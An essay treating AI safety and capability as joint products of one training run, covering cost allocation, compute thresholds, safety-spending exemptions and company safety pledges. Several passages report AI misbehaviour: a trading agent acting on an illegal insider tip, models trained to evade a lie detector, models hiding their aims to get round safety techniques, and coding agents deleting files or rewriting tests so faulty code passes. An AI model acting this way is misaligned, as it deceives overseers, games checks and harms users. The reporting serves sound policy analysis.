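# Capability and safety as joint products of one AI training run: cost allocation and the governance of frontier AI

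## Joint products, by-products and the stages of a training run

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system trained at or near the largest scale any developer can afford. The training run gives the model its capabilities, which are the things it can do, whether or not anyone wants it to do them. Largely the same run also gives it properties that affect the risk of harm, such as honesty, a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or skill at breaking into computers. The developer pays one bill for both, mostly for computing time, and the bill doesn't separate spending on capability from spending on safety.

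Manufacturers face the same difficulty whenever one process yields several goods, and accountants have rules for dividing the cost. Under one of these rules, they assign no cost to a minor by-product. Whether that rule fits frontier AI depends on whether developers can separate safety from capability in training, and whether accountants can separate them in the books. This also matters for regulation, because lawmakers use the cost and computing power of a training run to decide which models and firms a law covers, so someone has to decide what counts toward those totals.

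No published work appears to apply the by-product rule to AI training, so the comparison is an analogy still being tested. The closest accounting study, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), addresses ambiguities in measuring a model's total development cost and computation, which is a separate problem from dividing that total among the products of training.

### Joint production and joint cost

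Crude oil is the usual example of joint production, in which one process yields two or more outputs together. A refinery heats the oil and separates it by boiling point. According to Penn State's *An Overview of Refinery Products and Processes*, liquefied petroleum gas boils off at the lowest temperature, followed by petrol (gasoline), jet fuel, diesel and fuel oil, and the residue becomes asphalt. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that American refineries get about 19 to 20 gallons of petrol and 11 to 13 gallons of low-sulphur distillate, most of it sold as diesel, from a 42-gallon barrel. Refiners shift these proportions from month to month as demand changes, but they cannot turn a barrel into diesel alone. Chlorine makers have even less choice, because they run an electric current through brine and the chemistry fixes how much caustic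 soda they get with each tonne of chlorine.

The price of the crude and the cost of distilling it are joint costs. The refiner incurs them before anyone can tell the outputs apart, so they belong to no single output. The stage at which the outputs become separately identifiable is the split-off point, a term that India's institute of cost accountants (ICMAI) defines in its *Cost Accounting Standard on Joint Costs*. Costs after that point are easy to assign. The cost of stripping sulphur out of the diesel, for example, belongs to diesel. Giving up one of the outputs may not reduce the joint costs, according to a textbook from OpenStax CNX. A refiner who stopped selling asphalt would still need the same crude.

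The rule depends on net realisable value, which is the expected selling price of a good less the costs of finishing and selling it. LibreTexts' *Joint Costs and By Products* gives the example of a sawmill whose logs yield a better and a worse grade of timber. The mill can sell the worse grade rough at $0.30 a board foot, or spend another $0.05 a board foot to sand and prime it and sell it at $0.45. Leaving selling costs aside, the finished timber has a net realisable value of $0.40 a board foot, $0.10 more than the rough timber, so finishing all 200,000 board feet of the worse grade gains the mill $20,000. The price of the log does not affect the decision, since the mill pays it either way. The $0.05 is an incremental cost, the extra cost of one output when the rest of production is going ahead anyway, and it is a much firmer number than any share of the log's cost.

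### The rule for by-products

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets the accounting rules that companies in many countries follow. Its standard on goods held for sale is *International Accounting Standard 2 Inventories* (IAS 2). The present version dates from December 2003, and the IASB's *IAS 2 Inventories* lists only minor amendments since then. *Measurement of inventories*, from the Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB), uses the same wording for paragraph 14, the passage that matters here.

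Under paragraph 14, a firm whose process makes more than one product at once must divide the processing cost on a "rational and consistent basis" if it cannot identify each product's cost separately. The board gives relative sales value as an example, measured either at the split-off point or when production is complete. Other formulas give different answers. The board regards most by-products as immaterial, meaning too small to affect anyone's reading of the accounts. Firms often carry an immaterial by-product at its net realisable value instead of allocating it a share of the joint cost by formula. They deduct that value from the cost of the main product, which bears the rest.

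Suppose a process has a joint cost of 1,000. The main product sells for 1,500 and the by-product for 20, and neither needs further work or selling expense. Under the by-product rule, the main product costs 1,000 − 20 = 980. If the firm instead divides the joint cost by sales value, the main product bears 1,500/1,520 of it, or about 987, and the by-product bears about 13. The main product's cost therefore differs by about 7, or 0.7 per cent, between the two methods. As LibreTexts points out, the allocation method changes neither total cost nor total profit, which is 520 in both cases.

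The shortcut matters more as the by-product becomes more valuable. If J is the joint cost, M the main product's sales value and B the by-product's net realisable value, the by-product rule assigns the main product a cost of J − B, while division by sales value assigns it J × M/(M + B). The gap between them is B × (M + B − J)/(M + B), which is the by-product's value multiplied by the profit margin on the whole process. In the example, the gap is 20 × 520/1,520, or about 6.8. At a given margin, the gap is proportional to the by-product's value, and a more valuable by-product also raises the margin.

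| By-product's net realisable value | Main product's cost under the by-product rule | Main product's cost under division by sales value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 987 | 7 |
| 150 | 850 | 909 | 59 |
| 600 | 400 | 714 | 314 |

At some point down the table, the by-product becomes a joint product and the shortcut starts to mislead, but neither standard sets a percentage for that point. ICMAI describes a by-product as an output of some value that arises incidentally, and a joint product as one with a "sufficiently high saleable value" to count as a main product. IASB relies on the accountant to judge what is material.

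Both tests are based on the money the firm expects to receive, so "minor" means minor in sales value, regardless of other consequences. A by-product that sells for 20 and poisons a river enters the cost calculation in the same way as one that sells for 20 and causes no harm.

### Petrol, and the cost of waste

Petrol was once a by-product in this sense. Edwin Drake drilled his Pennsylvania oil well in 1859 to get kerosene for lamps. According to EIA's *History of gasoline*, distillation also produced petrol, which he threw away because he had no use for it. The agency says petrol was recognised as a valuable fuel in 1892, with the arrival of the automobile. By 1920 there were 9 million petrol vehicles on American roads. Petrol now makes up nearly half the volume of what American refineries produce from a barrel of crude oil.

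Chris Wells, a professor of environmental studies at Macalester College, calls early petrol a "flammable byproduct" in WTOP's *Gasoline was the fuel no one wanted until it changed everything* (2026). The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, sponsored the series in which the article appeared, but the EIA's account agrees with it on the facts. Petrol could burn a building down, but it was labelled a by-product in the books because its sales value was close to nothing. The label changed because someone built a machine that ran on petrol, although the liquid itself had stayed much the same. A refiner in the 1870s could leave petrol out of the division of costs without harm, but doing so in 1920 would have badly distorted the figure for the cost of kerosene.

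Some outputs have a negative value because the firm must pay to dispose of them. ICMAI tells firms to take the value of scrap and waste, subtract the cost of disposal, and deduct the result from the cost of the joint product. If a residue sells for 20 and costs 70 to dispose of, its net value is −50. Deducting −50 means adding 50, so the main product in the earlier example would cost 1,050. Microsoft's *By-products*, a guide for manufacturers, describes the same approach in business software, where a by-product can be used to add disposal costs to the main item.

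This does not capture every cost. Under IAS 2, a firm leaves abnormal amounts of waste out of the cost of its goods and books them as an expense of the period in which they occur. ICMAI also excludes penalties and damages paid to authorities or other third parties from product cost. A refinery that pays a town for a spill will therefore show the payment in its accounts, but not in its cost per barrel. If it never pays, the harm does not appear in its accounts at all.

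### How developers train a frontier model

Training begins with the choice of data. Developers gather text, computer code, images and other material, remove duplicates and rubbish, and decide how much of each kind to use. To make the model safer, they may also remove documents on dangerous subjects or add documents that illustrate good conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took the second approach and found that inserting synthetic documents into an ordinary training mix improved the model's starting tendencies, with a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper judges such methods partly by their "safety tax", the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safer.

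In the next stage, pretraining, the developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. For each prediction, the computer calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can continue almost any text. To do that well, the model has to learn grammar, chemistry, programming and a good deal about how people deceive one another. None of the calculations are labelled as being for safety or for capability.

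Developers and regulators measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in legal thresholds.

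A pretrained model continues text, but it is a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples that show the desired behaviour, such as answering a question well, refusing a dangerous request or carrying out a task step by step. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as pretraining, by the same method.

The mixture of examples at this stage can make a large difference to safety. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. It measured capability as the success rate on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, and safety as the share of attacks avoided on a test called OS-BLIND. Agents fine-tuned on capability examples alone scored 49.0 per cent on the tasks and 6.7 per cent on the attacks. Adding the full set of safety examples raised the scores to 49.7 and 66.3 per cent. Most of the improvement came from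 examples of refusal, since adding only those to the capability examples gave 67.7 per cent on the attacks. A developer could put a price on the refusal examples, much as the sawmill can put a price on sanding, but that price would leave out the cost of the pretraining that the model needed in order to learn from them.

Reinforcement learning replaces worked examples with scores. The model produces many attempts at a task, and a grader marks them. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Beyond Task Completion*, the researchers followed their mixed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning aimed at capability. Task success rose from 49.7 to 54.2 per cent, while attack avoidance fell from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent. A stage aimed at one output therefore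 also changed the other, though only slightly in this case.

Some developers treat the whole sequence as a single design problem. *JT-SAFE-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model designed for both general intelligence and safety, with added context in the pretraining data, changes to the pretraining procedure and further safety work afterwards. A separate safety cost would be hard to identify in the invoices for such a model.

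Evaluation tests, for example, how well the model writes code, whether it will help with a weapon, and whether it behaves differently under observation. It overlaps with the other stages. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by METR, which itself tests frontier models, finds that developers typically plan evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions under which a company would halt development or deployment.

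At release, the developer either keeps the model on its own machines and sells access, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Selling access lets it add filters and monitoring around the model, at additional cost. It cannot recall the weights once it has published them.

Pretraining looks like a pure joint cost. Some later inputs, such as a batch of refusal examples, a team of testers or a filter, have a clear purpose and price. Yet the outputs never separate as a refinery's do. Honesty, programming skill and knowledge of poisons sit in the same weights, and a customer who gets one gets the others. In ICMAI's terms, safety work may have identifiable costs before its output has split off from the other outputs.

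Before dividing the cost of a training run, an accountant must decide which costs belong to it, because the same chips may train a model one day and serve customers the next. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute in a financial filing as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The economist Li Gan quotes the phrase in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a study of how a laboratory should divide that pool.

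### Three kinds of safety-relevant output

"Safety" covers several things that come out of training, and they do not resemble one another in accounting terms.

Wanted properties, such as honesty or reliable refusal of dangerous requests, resemble a product because people value them and will sometimes pay for them. A bank, for example, has little use for a model that reveals one customer's details to another. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the example of driverless cars, which consumers are unlikely to buy unless both performance and safety are high. But these properties have no market price separate from the model's, so there is no obvious figure to use when testing whether their sales value is minor. If buyers would reject a model that lacked one of them, that property's value might be a large part of the whole price, which would make it a joint product. Its sales value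 might be close to zero if buyers neither notice nor care about it, however much it matters to everyone else.

Dangerous skills resemble waste in that they come with general ability, often without anyone having asked for them, and the developer spends money on containing them. They differ from it in two ways. A refiner can drain a residue into a tank and have it carted off, whereas a developer has to train against the skill, filter requests or watch for misuse while the skill may remain in the weights. A dangerous skill can also be waste to one user and a product to another at the same time, whereas petrol took about a generation to go from nuisance to main product. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people defending that software as well as to intruders.

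Test results and research findings are like the assay report on a shipment of ore. The report is separate from the ore, and its cost is easy to trace because somebody ordered the test. Its value comes from the decisions people make after reading it. Findings also remain useful over time. Gan models safety research as building a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger from every later, more capable system. A cost rule that charged the whole expense to the current model would miss those later benefits, and a rule based only on sales value would assign the findings no value.

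An accountant who recorded all of this under a single heading would offset a product against a waste and add the cost of the paperwork. A developer could then report a large sum spent on safety when most of it had gone on measuring dangers that remained in the model. IAS 2 would not solve this problem, because it covers goods that a firm holds for sale and the supplies it uses up in making them or in providing services. A developer that sells access to a model keeps the model, and it usually does not sell its test results.

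Economists model the production of AI safety in different ways. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) treats safety much like an ordinary input that firms buy separately. Each firm decides how many data points to collect for safety training, and the cost rises in proportion to the number. Gan gives safety research its own share of the laboratory's compute, but allows for the research to advance capability as well.

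The model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* comes nearer to joint production. Developers divide their compute between performance and safety, and the level of performance also affects how much safety the remaining compute achieves. A parameter θ sets the size of this effect. When θ is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in performance lowers safety by about half a per cent if spending on safety stays the same. A high θ means a large safety tax. At zero there is no tax, and below zero better performance increases safety without extra spending on it. If θ were well below zero for frontier models, there would be a case for allocating none of the cost to safety.

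## The view that safety comes with capability and needs no cost share

Some researchers and AI companies hold that a developer who builds a more capable model largely gets a safer one too. In the technical version of this view, ordinary training already teaches a model to do what its developer intends. In the commercial version, customers won't buy models that misbehave, so firms have to fix the misbehaviour to sell them. Proponents aren't discussing how to divide the cost of a training run, but if they are right, there is a fair case for treating safety as a by-product, since the developer would get it anyway and nobody would learn much from giving it a share of the joint cost.

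The technical version of this view is called "alignment by default", where alignment means that a model pursues the aims people want it to pursue. An early post, *Alignment By Default*, considered what would happen if researchers kept adding data and computing power and using whatever worked, and put the chance of an aligned result at about 10 per cent. The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso is much more confident, and argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that "intent-alignment is basically happening". Intent-alignment is narrower and means that a model does what its developer intends.

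Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes mostly from experiments that other people see as warnings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put a ChatGPT-powered trading agent in a simulated firm, where it was given an illegal tip about a merger, was told that everyone was counting on it, and bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso compares the agent to a subordinate guessing what the managers wanted, and notes that Apollo could move the rate of misconduct to nearly 0 or nearly 100 per cent by changing the agent's instructions. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, then trained the model to avoid setting it off, and lies fell from 25 to 5 per cent. Garriga-Alonso's explanation is that models learn what people consider good and bad during pretraining, so a little further training is enough to push them towards the good, and each aligned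 model can then help supervise its successor.

This is the best technical argument for the by-product label, because it attributes good conduct to pretraining, which developers pay for anyway. But the experiments suggest that alignment is cheap rather than free. Somebody had to write the instruction against insider trading, and Cundy and Gleave had to build the detector and train against it. Garriga-Alonso admits to not being fully convinced and says developers should "still do all the obvious things for alignment".

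The argument also relies on models' written reasoning, which Garriga-Alonso finds mostly honest. Anthropic is less confident in the filing it made before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models are now better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

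### Safety as part of what customers buy

Anthropic's executives make the commercial argument for this view. In a Stanford business school interview (McDowell 2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, was asked about the tension between safety and revenue. She replied that most of the revenue comes from businesses, which don't want a model that makes things up or produces harmful output. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn 2025), her brother Dario, the chief executive, described "synergies" between safety research and products that appeal to companies. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said the question was "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A Salesforce manager told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought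 its model was more secure.

If customers buy capability and safety together, safety looks like a quality of the main product, as octane rating is a quality of petrol. Refiners don't account for octane separately. But the more customers will pay for safety, the less it resembles a by-product, so commercial demand supports giving safety no share of the costs only if safety is not a separate output.

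It is also hard to tell how much customers pay for safety, since they pay one price for the whole model. Kahn thinks Claude won business customers largely by outperforming rivals at tasks those customers cared about, above all coding. The market can also reward harmful products, depending on who the customer is. Dario Amodei told Kahn that consumer companies tend to earn their money from advertising, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. Daniela Amodei made a similar point at Stanford about social media, whose developers pursued rapid growth and unintentionally harmed teenagers.

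She said that a tension has appeared over time even with business customers. Anthropic held back a new class of model, Mythos, because of its potential for cyber warfare, although customers were asking for it. Dario Amodei has been blunter about commercial pressure. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". Safety would relieve that pressure if it reliably attracted customers.

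A company addressing investors also has a reason to make safety sound cheap. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders are "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but will adopt the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. If customers repaid a company for adopting safety measures first, it would not need to wait for its rivals.

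### Harm to people who are not customers

The main weakness of the commercial argument is that customers pay only for the reliability they notice. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* describes coding agents that delete important files or rewrite tests so that faulty code passes. On this account, the cause is that training taught the agent to make the tests pass, which is not always what the user wanted. Customers who lose their files complain or leave, so the developer has a strong reason to fix the problem. But if the same agent helps an intruder shut down a hospital's computers, the intruder is the customer and has no complaint. The hospital bears the cost, which economists call an externality because it falls on people outside the sale.

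Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that the company covers AI's risks to its shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti's register of AI harms, compiled with Oxfam, has 103 entries, including a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. The register covers AI in general, so its entries don't measure what Claude has done. They do show that harm tends to fall on people who, like the person flagged for fraud, did not buy the AI and so had no purchase to withhold.

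Anthropic's legal form implies the same gap, because a duty to balance two sets of interests would be unnecessary if they always coincided. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A developer earns $10 billion a year from a model and is considering a safeguard that stops it from helping with attacks on outsiders' computers. Customers would pay $50 million a year more for a model with the safeguard, or 0.5 per cent of sales, which is minor by any accountant's standard. Without it, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that costs outsiders $100 billion. With it, the chance is 1 per cent. The expected harm avoided is therefore

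(0.02 − 0.01) × $100 billion = $1 billion a year,

which is 20 times the safeguard's sales value.

Courts could close part of the gap by making the developer pay for the damage, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer could pay at most $30 billion, the safeguard would save it 0.01 × $30 billion = $300 million a year in expected damages, even if victims always won in court. The table shows what the developer would decide at two prices for the safeguard.

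| What the developer counts | Yearly value of the safeguard | Buys it at $200 million a year? | Buys it at $500 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | $50 million | No | No |
| Extra sales and the damages it could pay | $350 million | Yes | No |
| Extra sales and all harm to outsiders | $1,050 million | Yes | Yes |

Insurance could in principle cover the damages that the developer can't. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

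Defenders of the commercial view reply that companies with public chatbots don't want them to give out weapon instructions, even if the victims would be strangers, because the scandal would hurt the company. Governments, journalists and a developer's own board may also make it impossible to release a model that frightens people. This pressure turns some social value into market value, and it probably explains much of the safety work companies do now. It works best for dangers that outsiders can see and trace to a particular model. It gives a developer much less reason to spend money on making sure a model isn't concealing its aims, because buyers and journalists can't tell a model that is from one that isn't.

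### Cost, effort and worth

A cost share measures neither worth nor effort, so an accountant could accept every figure in the table and still give safety a zero share. Kahn lists several things Anthropic does to keep Claude secure: it screens papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, runs separate models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, employs people to attack the model in search of weaknesses, and investigates suspicious users. Each has its own wage or computing bill, which would stay in the accounts even if safety's share of the joint cost were zero. The safeguard in the example would still be worth more than a billion dollars a year.

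This view is correct as accounting, but managers under pressure may read a zero cost share as permission to cut safety work. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. That is a good question, but a larger cost share for safety wouldn't settle it, because the sales a developer loses by delaying a model aren't part of the training cost, however accountants divide it. The outcome depends on who makes the final decision. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board, although Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

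### Whether a division would change any decision

Dividing the cost of a run takes work, and the developer may have no use for the result. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and the developer could add a batch of refusal examples for another $2 million. The accountants might assign none of the $1 billion to safety, or 10 per cent, or 40 per cent. The run costs the same in every case, and the decision about the batch depends on whether it is worth $2 million. A high share could even mislead a manager, who might see $400 million assigned to safety and expect to save that much by dropping it, when the saving would be $2 million.

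There is no good reply to this argument when it is applied to choices within a run that is going ahead anyway. It no longer holds when someone outside the company acts on the cost share. If a law exempted safety spending from a cost threshold, the share could determine whether the developer fell under the law, and the developer might plan its runs accordingly. The developer could not avoid the question by declining to divide the cost, because that would assign nothing to safety and the entire billion to capability.

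### Relabelling product work as safety

A separate safety account would also tempt companies to fill it with work they were going to do anyway. When engineers stop a coding agent from deleting files, the company can honestly describe the work as either fixing a bug or correcting misalignment. If safety spending earned a tax break or public praise, companies would put more of this work in the safety account without changing what their engineers do. Classifying work by Jensen's question, whether the model does what the customer asked, would count much of ordinary product engineering as safety. An essay in Reboot goes further, arguing that developers' need to sell products casts doubt on whether the methods they call alignment are well suited to averting catastrophe.

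However, a company with no safety account would still be tempted to mislabel its spending, since it could call its whole budget safety work and outsiders would have no figure to check. It would help more to limit the account to work that customers would not pay for. This would exclude the fix for deleted files and include most of the cost of the safeguard against attacks on outsiders. Auditors would struggle to apply that test, because the developer knows far more about what its customers will pay for. Chakravorti suggests reporting something other than spending. In a proposed "Public Risk Statement", a company would have to explain what has worked, including who checks the AI and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. A company could not improve those answers by relabeling an engineer's wages.

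### What would have to be true

A zero cost share for safety is right only if the safety that society wants rises with the capability that developers sell. That safety includes more than obedience, because a model that follows instructions perfectly will also follow a poisoner's. Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is nearly solved, still lists bioterrorism among the world's biggest remaining problems. Society also wants a model to refuse some paying customers and to stay honest where nobody can check. If these properties need their own data, tests or a delayed release, capability alone does not produce them.

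Safety needs no cost share only if it is also minor, and the right measure of that depends on what the figure is for. In accounts that value goods for sale, the measure is sales value, and the safeguard, at 0.5 per cent of revenue, is clearly minor. For a law meant to prevent disasters, the measure is expected harm, and the same safeguard prevents harm equal to a tenth of the developer's revenue. That would make it a joint product even if it cost nothing extra to produce.

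## The view that safety is a separate cost that can be budgeted and exempted

Some researchers think developers' records are enough to build a separate safety budget. A developer that pays contractors to write refusal examples gets an invoice for them, and it can work out from its logs what the computing for a round of weapons tests cost. On their view, a company can list, fund and report the work it does only to reduce risk, and lawmakers can exclude that work from the total that decides whether a law applies. Nobody has to divide the cost of pretraining between safety and capability, because all of it counts towards capability.

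The view is well supported when the safety work comes after the model is finished. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic restricts Mythos to trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life-sciences work. If the differences are in filters and access checks around the model, Anthropic could price them as easily as the sawmill prices sanding, but safety work that changes the weights is harder to price.

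### Seven principles for counting cost and compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, turns this view into accounting rules. The three wrote it for regulators who use development cost and training compute as rough proxies for how capable and risky a model is. They worry that developers will pick whichever way of counting keeps them below a threshold. Their principles, in brief, are:

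1. Count all the technical cost and compute a developer spends on a project, including data preparation, discarded versions and any "teacher" model whose outputs help to train the new one.
2. Leave out the cost of open models and datasets that the developer got free from others.
3. Let developers exempt work they do only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
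5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which can trigger legal duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the standards regularly.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier use DeepSeek-V3 to show why developers should include so much in their count. Its Chinese developer put the direct development costs at less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of making DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that the training relied on heavily. They also reject guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which developers would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches.

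Leaving out free resources creates a loophole, because a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it and treat it as free. The paper suggests counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

The paper excludes human labour from "development", so a safety team's wages are not counted and need no exemption. The remaining costs are mostly computing, data and bought-in services. The paper also describes human-written data as expensive, but it is unclear how to count data written by employees. A batch of refusal examples might add nothing to the total if employees wrote it, but add its full price if a contractor did.

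### The exemption for work that only reduces risk

A developer may leave out an activity if its sole purpose is to reduce risks to society and it does not make the model more capable. Casper, Bailey and Schreier give the examples of filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national-security risks. They want to avoid penalising developers for such work.

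Without an exemption for safety spending, a developer near a cost threshold could pay extra for adding safety training. Suppose a law applies to models that cost more than $100 million, and complying costs $3 million. A developer has spent $99.5 million and is considering $1 million of refusal training. If that training counts toward the threshold, the total rises to $100.5 million and the law applies, so the training effectively costs $4 million instead of the $1 million it would cost with the exemption.

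When a refinery pays to dispose of a worthless residue, ICMAI's cost accounting standard adds the expense to the cost of the main product. Training a model not to use a dangerous skill resembles disposal, so a cost accountant would include that expense in the model's cost, whereas the exemption excludes it. Both treatments can be right because the totals have different uses. A company uses a product's cost to work out how much it has to recover from customers. A regulator uses its total as a proxy for risk, and a model doesn't become more dangerous because its developer spent more on making it refuse. The developer would, however, have to keep a second set of accounts.

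A developer would also have a reason to record capability work in its safety accounts. The paper warns of this "safetywashing" and would make developers justify each exemption in the itemised report by explaining why the activity reduces risk without increasing capability. An auditor could then compare the explanation with the computing logs. The paper accepts that grey areas will remain, such as basic research that a developer later uses in a model.

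A developer's incentive to cheat depends on how much it could gain from a false claim. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a project that used 1.02 × 10^26 would be covered. If refusal training accounts for 0.1 per cent of that compute, exempting it leaves the total at about 1.019 × 10^26, still over the threshold. But if the developer relabels a reinforcement-learning stage that used 20 per cent of the compute, the total falls to about 0.82 × 10^26 and the law no longer covers the model. A developer well above the threshold could therefore gain from an inflated claim, even though an honest claim for refusal training would change the outcome only for developers very close to the threshold.

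A regulator could therefore cap the exemption at, say, 1 per cent of the total without losing much of its benefit. The cap would constrain testing, since running thousands of AI agents through long security exercises can use a lot of compute. Tests could have a higher cap, because a developer can log them apart from training more easily than it can separate one training aim from another.

### What the word "only" lets through

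To qualify for the exemption, an activity must pass both a test of purpose and a test of effect. Filtering abuse material out of the data easily passes both. Rerunning pretraining on the filtered data fails the test of effect, even if the filter was the only reason for the rerun, because the new run also produces all of the model's other abilities.

Refusal training usually has a clear safety purpose, but it can also affect capability. In *Beyond Task Completion*, the agents trained with added safety examples also did slightly better at their ordinary tasks. A strict auditor could call that an increase in capability and deny the exemption, which would be unreasonable for so small a change. A sensible rule would ignore gains below a stated size. Refusal training can also serve both safety and commercial purposes, as when a customer such as a bank wants the refusals as a product feature.

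Training on human feedback fits the exemption much less well. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score answers during reinforcement learning. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. The trained models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. Because the same process made the models more useful and less harmful, none of it would be exempt under a strict reading of "only".

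A developer can separate some of the inputs. In 2022, for example, Anthropic's researchers collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the cost of the harmlessness set could reasonably be exempted. But the cost of reinforcement learning that uses both sets together is joint, and an accountant cannot work out how to divide it from the split in the data.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal calculations are doing. Its purpose may be to detect deception, but its findings can later help engineers build better models. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a pattern it has already seen. The designers of H3, a different kind of language model, then used a task based on induction heads to find weaknesses in earlier designs and improve on them. An auditor who had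 approved the original study as pure safety research could not have foreseen this capability gain, which went to other researchers.

Tests for national-security risks have a similar weakness. To learn whether a model could help someone break into a power company's computers, the developer has to measure how well it breaks into computers. The safety team can use the result to decide what to guard against, but engineers can also use it to see what they could improve. The test should still be exempt, so long as the developer counts any later training on the same tasks.

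### Fixed shares of a research budget

Other proposals reserve a share of a total budget for safety. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors wrote in *Science* in 2024 that large technology companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. A company that accepted this figure would still have to decide which spending to count in the total.

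Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. This includes $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for the computing that served customers. Epoch could not separate staff costs from the other expenses in the remaining $2.9 billion. The table applies the one-third share, and a share of 20 per cent, to three possible totals.

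| What the share applies to | Total | One third | 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $4.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Everything except serving customers | $7.0 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| All spending | $9.7 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.9 billion |

A research and development budget probably lies between the top two rows, since it includes researchers' pay but not the sales department's. The amount promised could therefore vary by almost a billion dollars, even if everyone agreed on what counts as safety.

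In July 2023 OpenAI promised computing power instead of money. It said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and that a new Superalignment team would lead the work. Promising compute was sensible because a laboratory can have plenty of money and still be short of chips. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had $131 billion on hand, but he expects it to need more compute than the roughly $800 billion worth it had already committed to buying.

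The words "to date" made OpenAI's pledge smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity and sets aside 20 of them for four years. If its capacity doubles every year, it will have 800 units after three years, and the safety team's 20 units will be 2.5 per cent of the total.

OpenAI never came close to providing even the promised 20 per cent of compute, according to people familiar with the team who spoke to Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* in May 2024. They said the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said when he resigned that month that the team had been struggling for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. The public learned about the shortfall from insiders. A yearly report of the compute promised and used would have revealed it sooner.

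It also matters whether a target counts research or only final training runs. Epoch's researchers estimate that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. A company could therefore meet a one-third target entirely through experiments, without applying any of the results to a model it sells. But a regulator who looked only at final runs would miss most of the places where safety research happens.

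### What company accounts disclose

American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development expense, but not how much of it is for AI safety. Anthropic has a legal duty to balance other interests against those of its stockholders, but that duty does not set a safety budget either.

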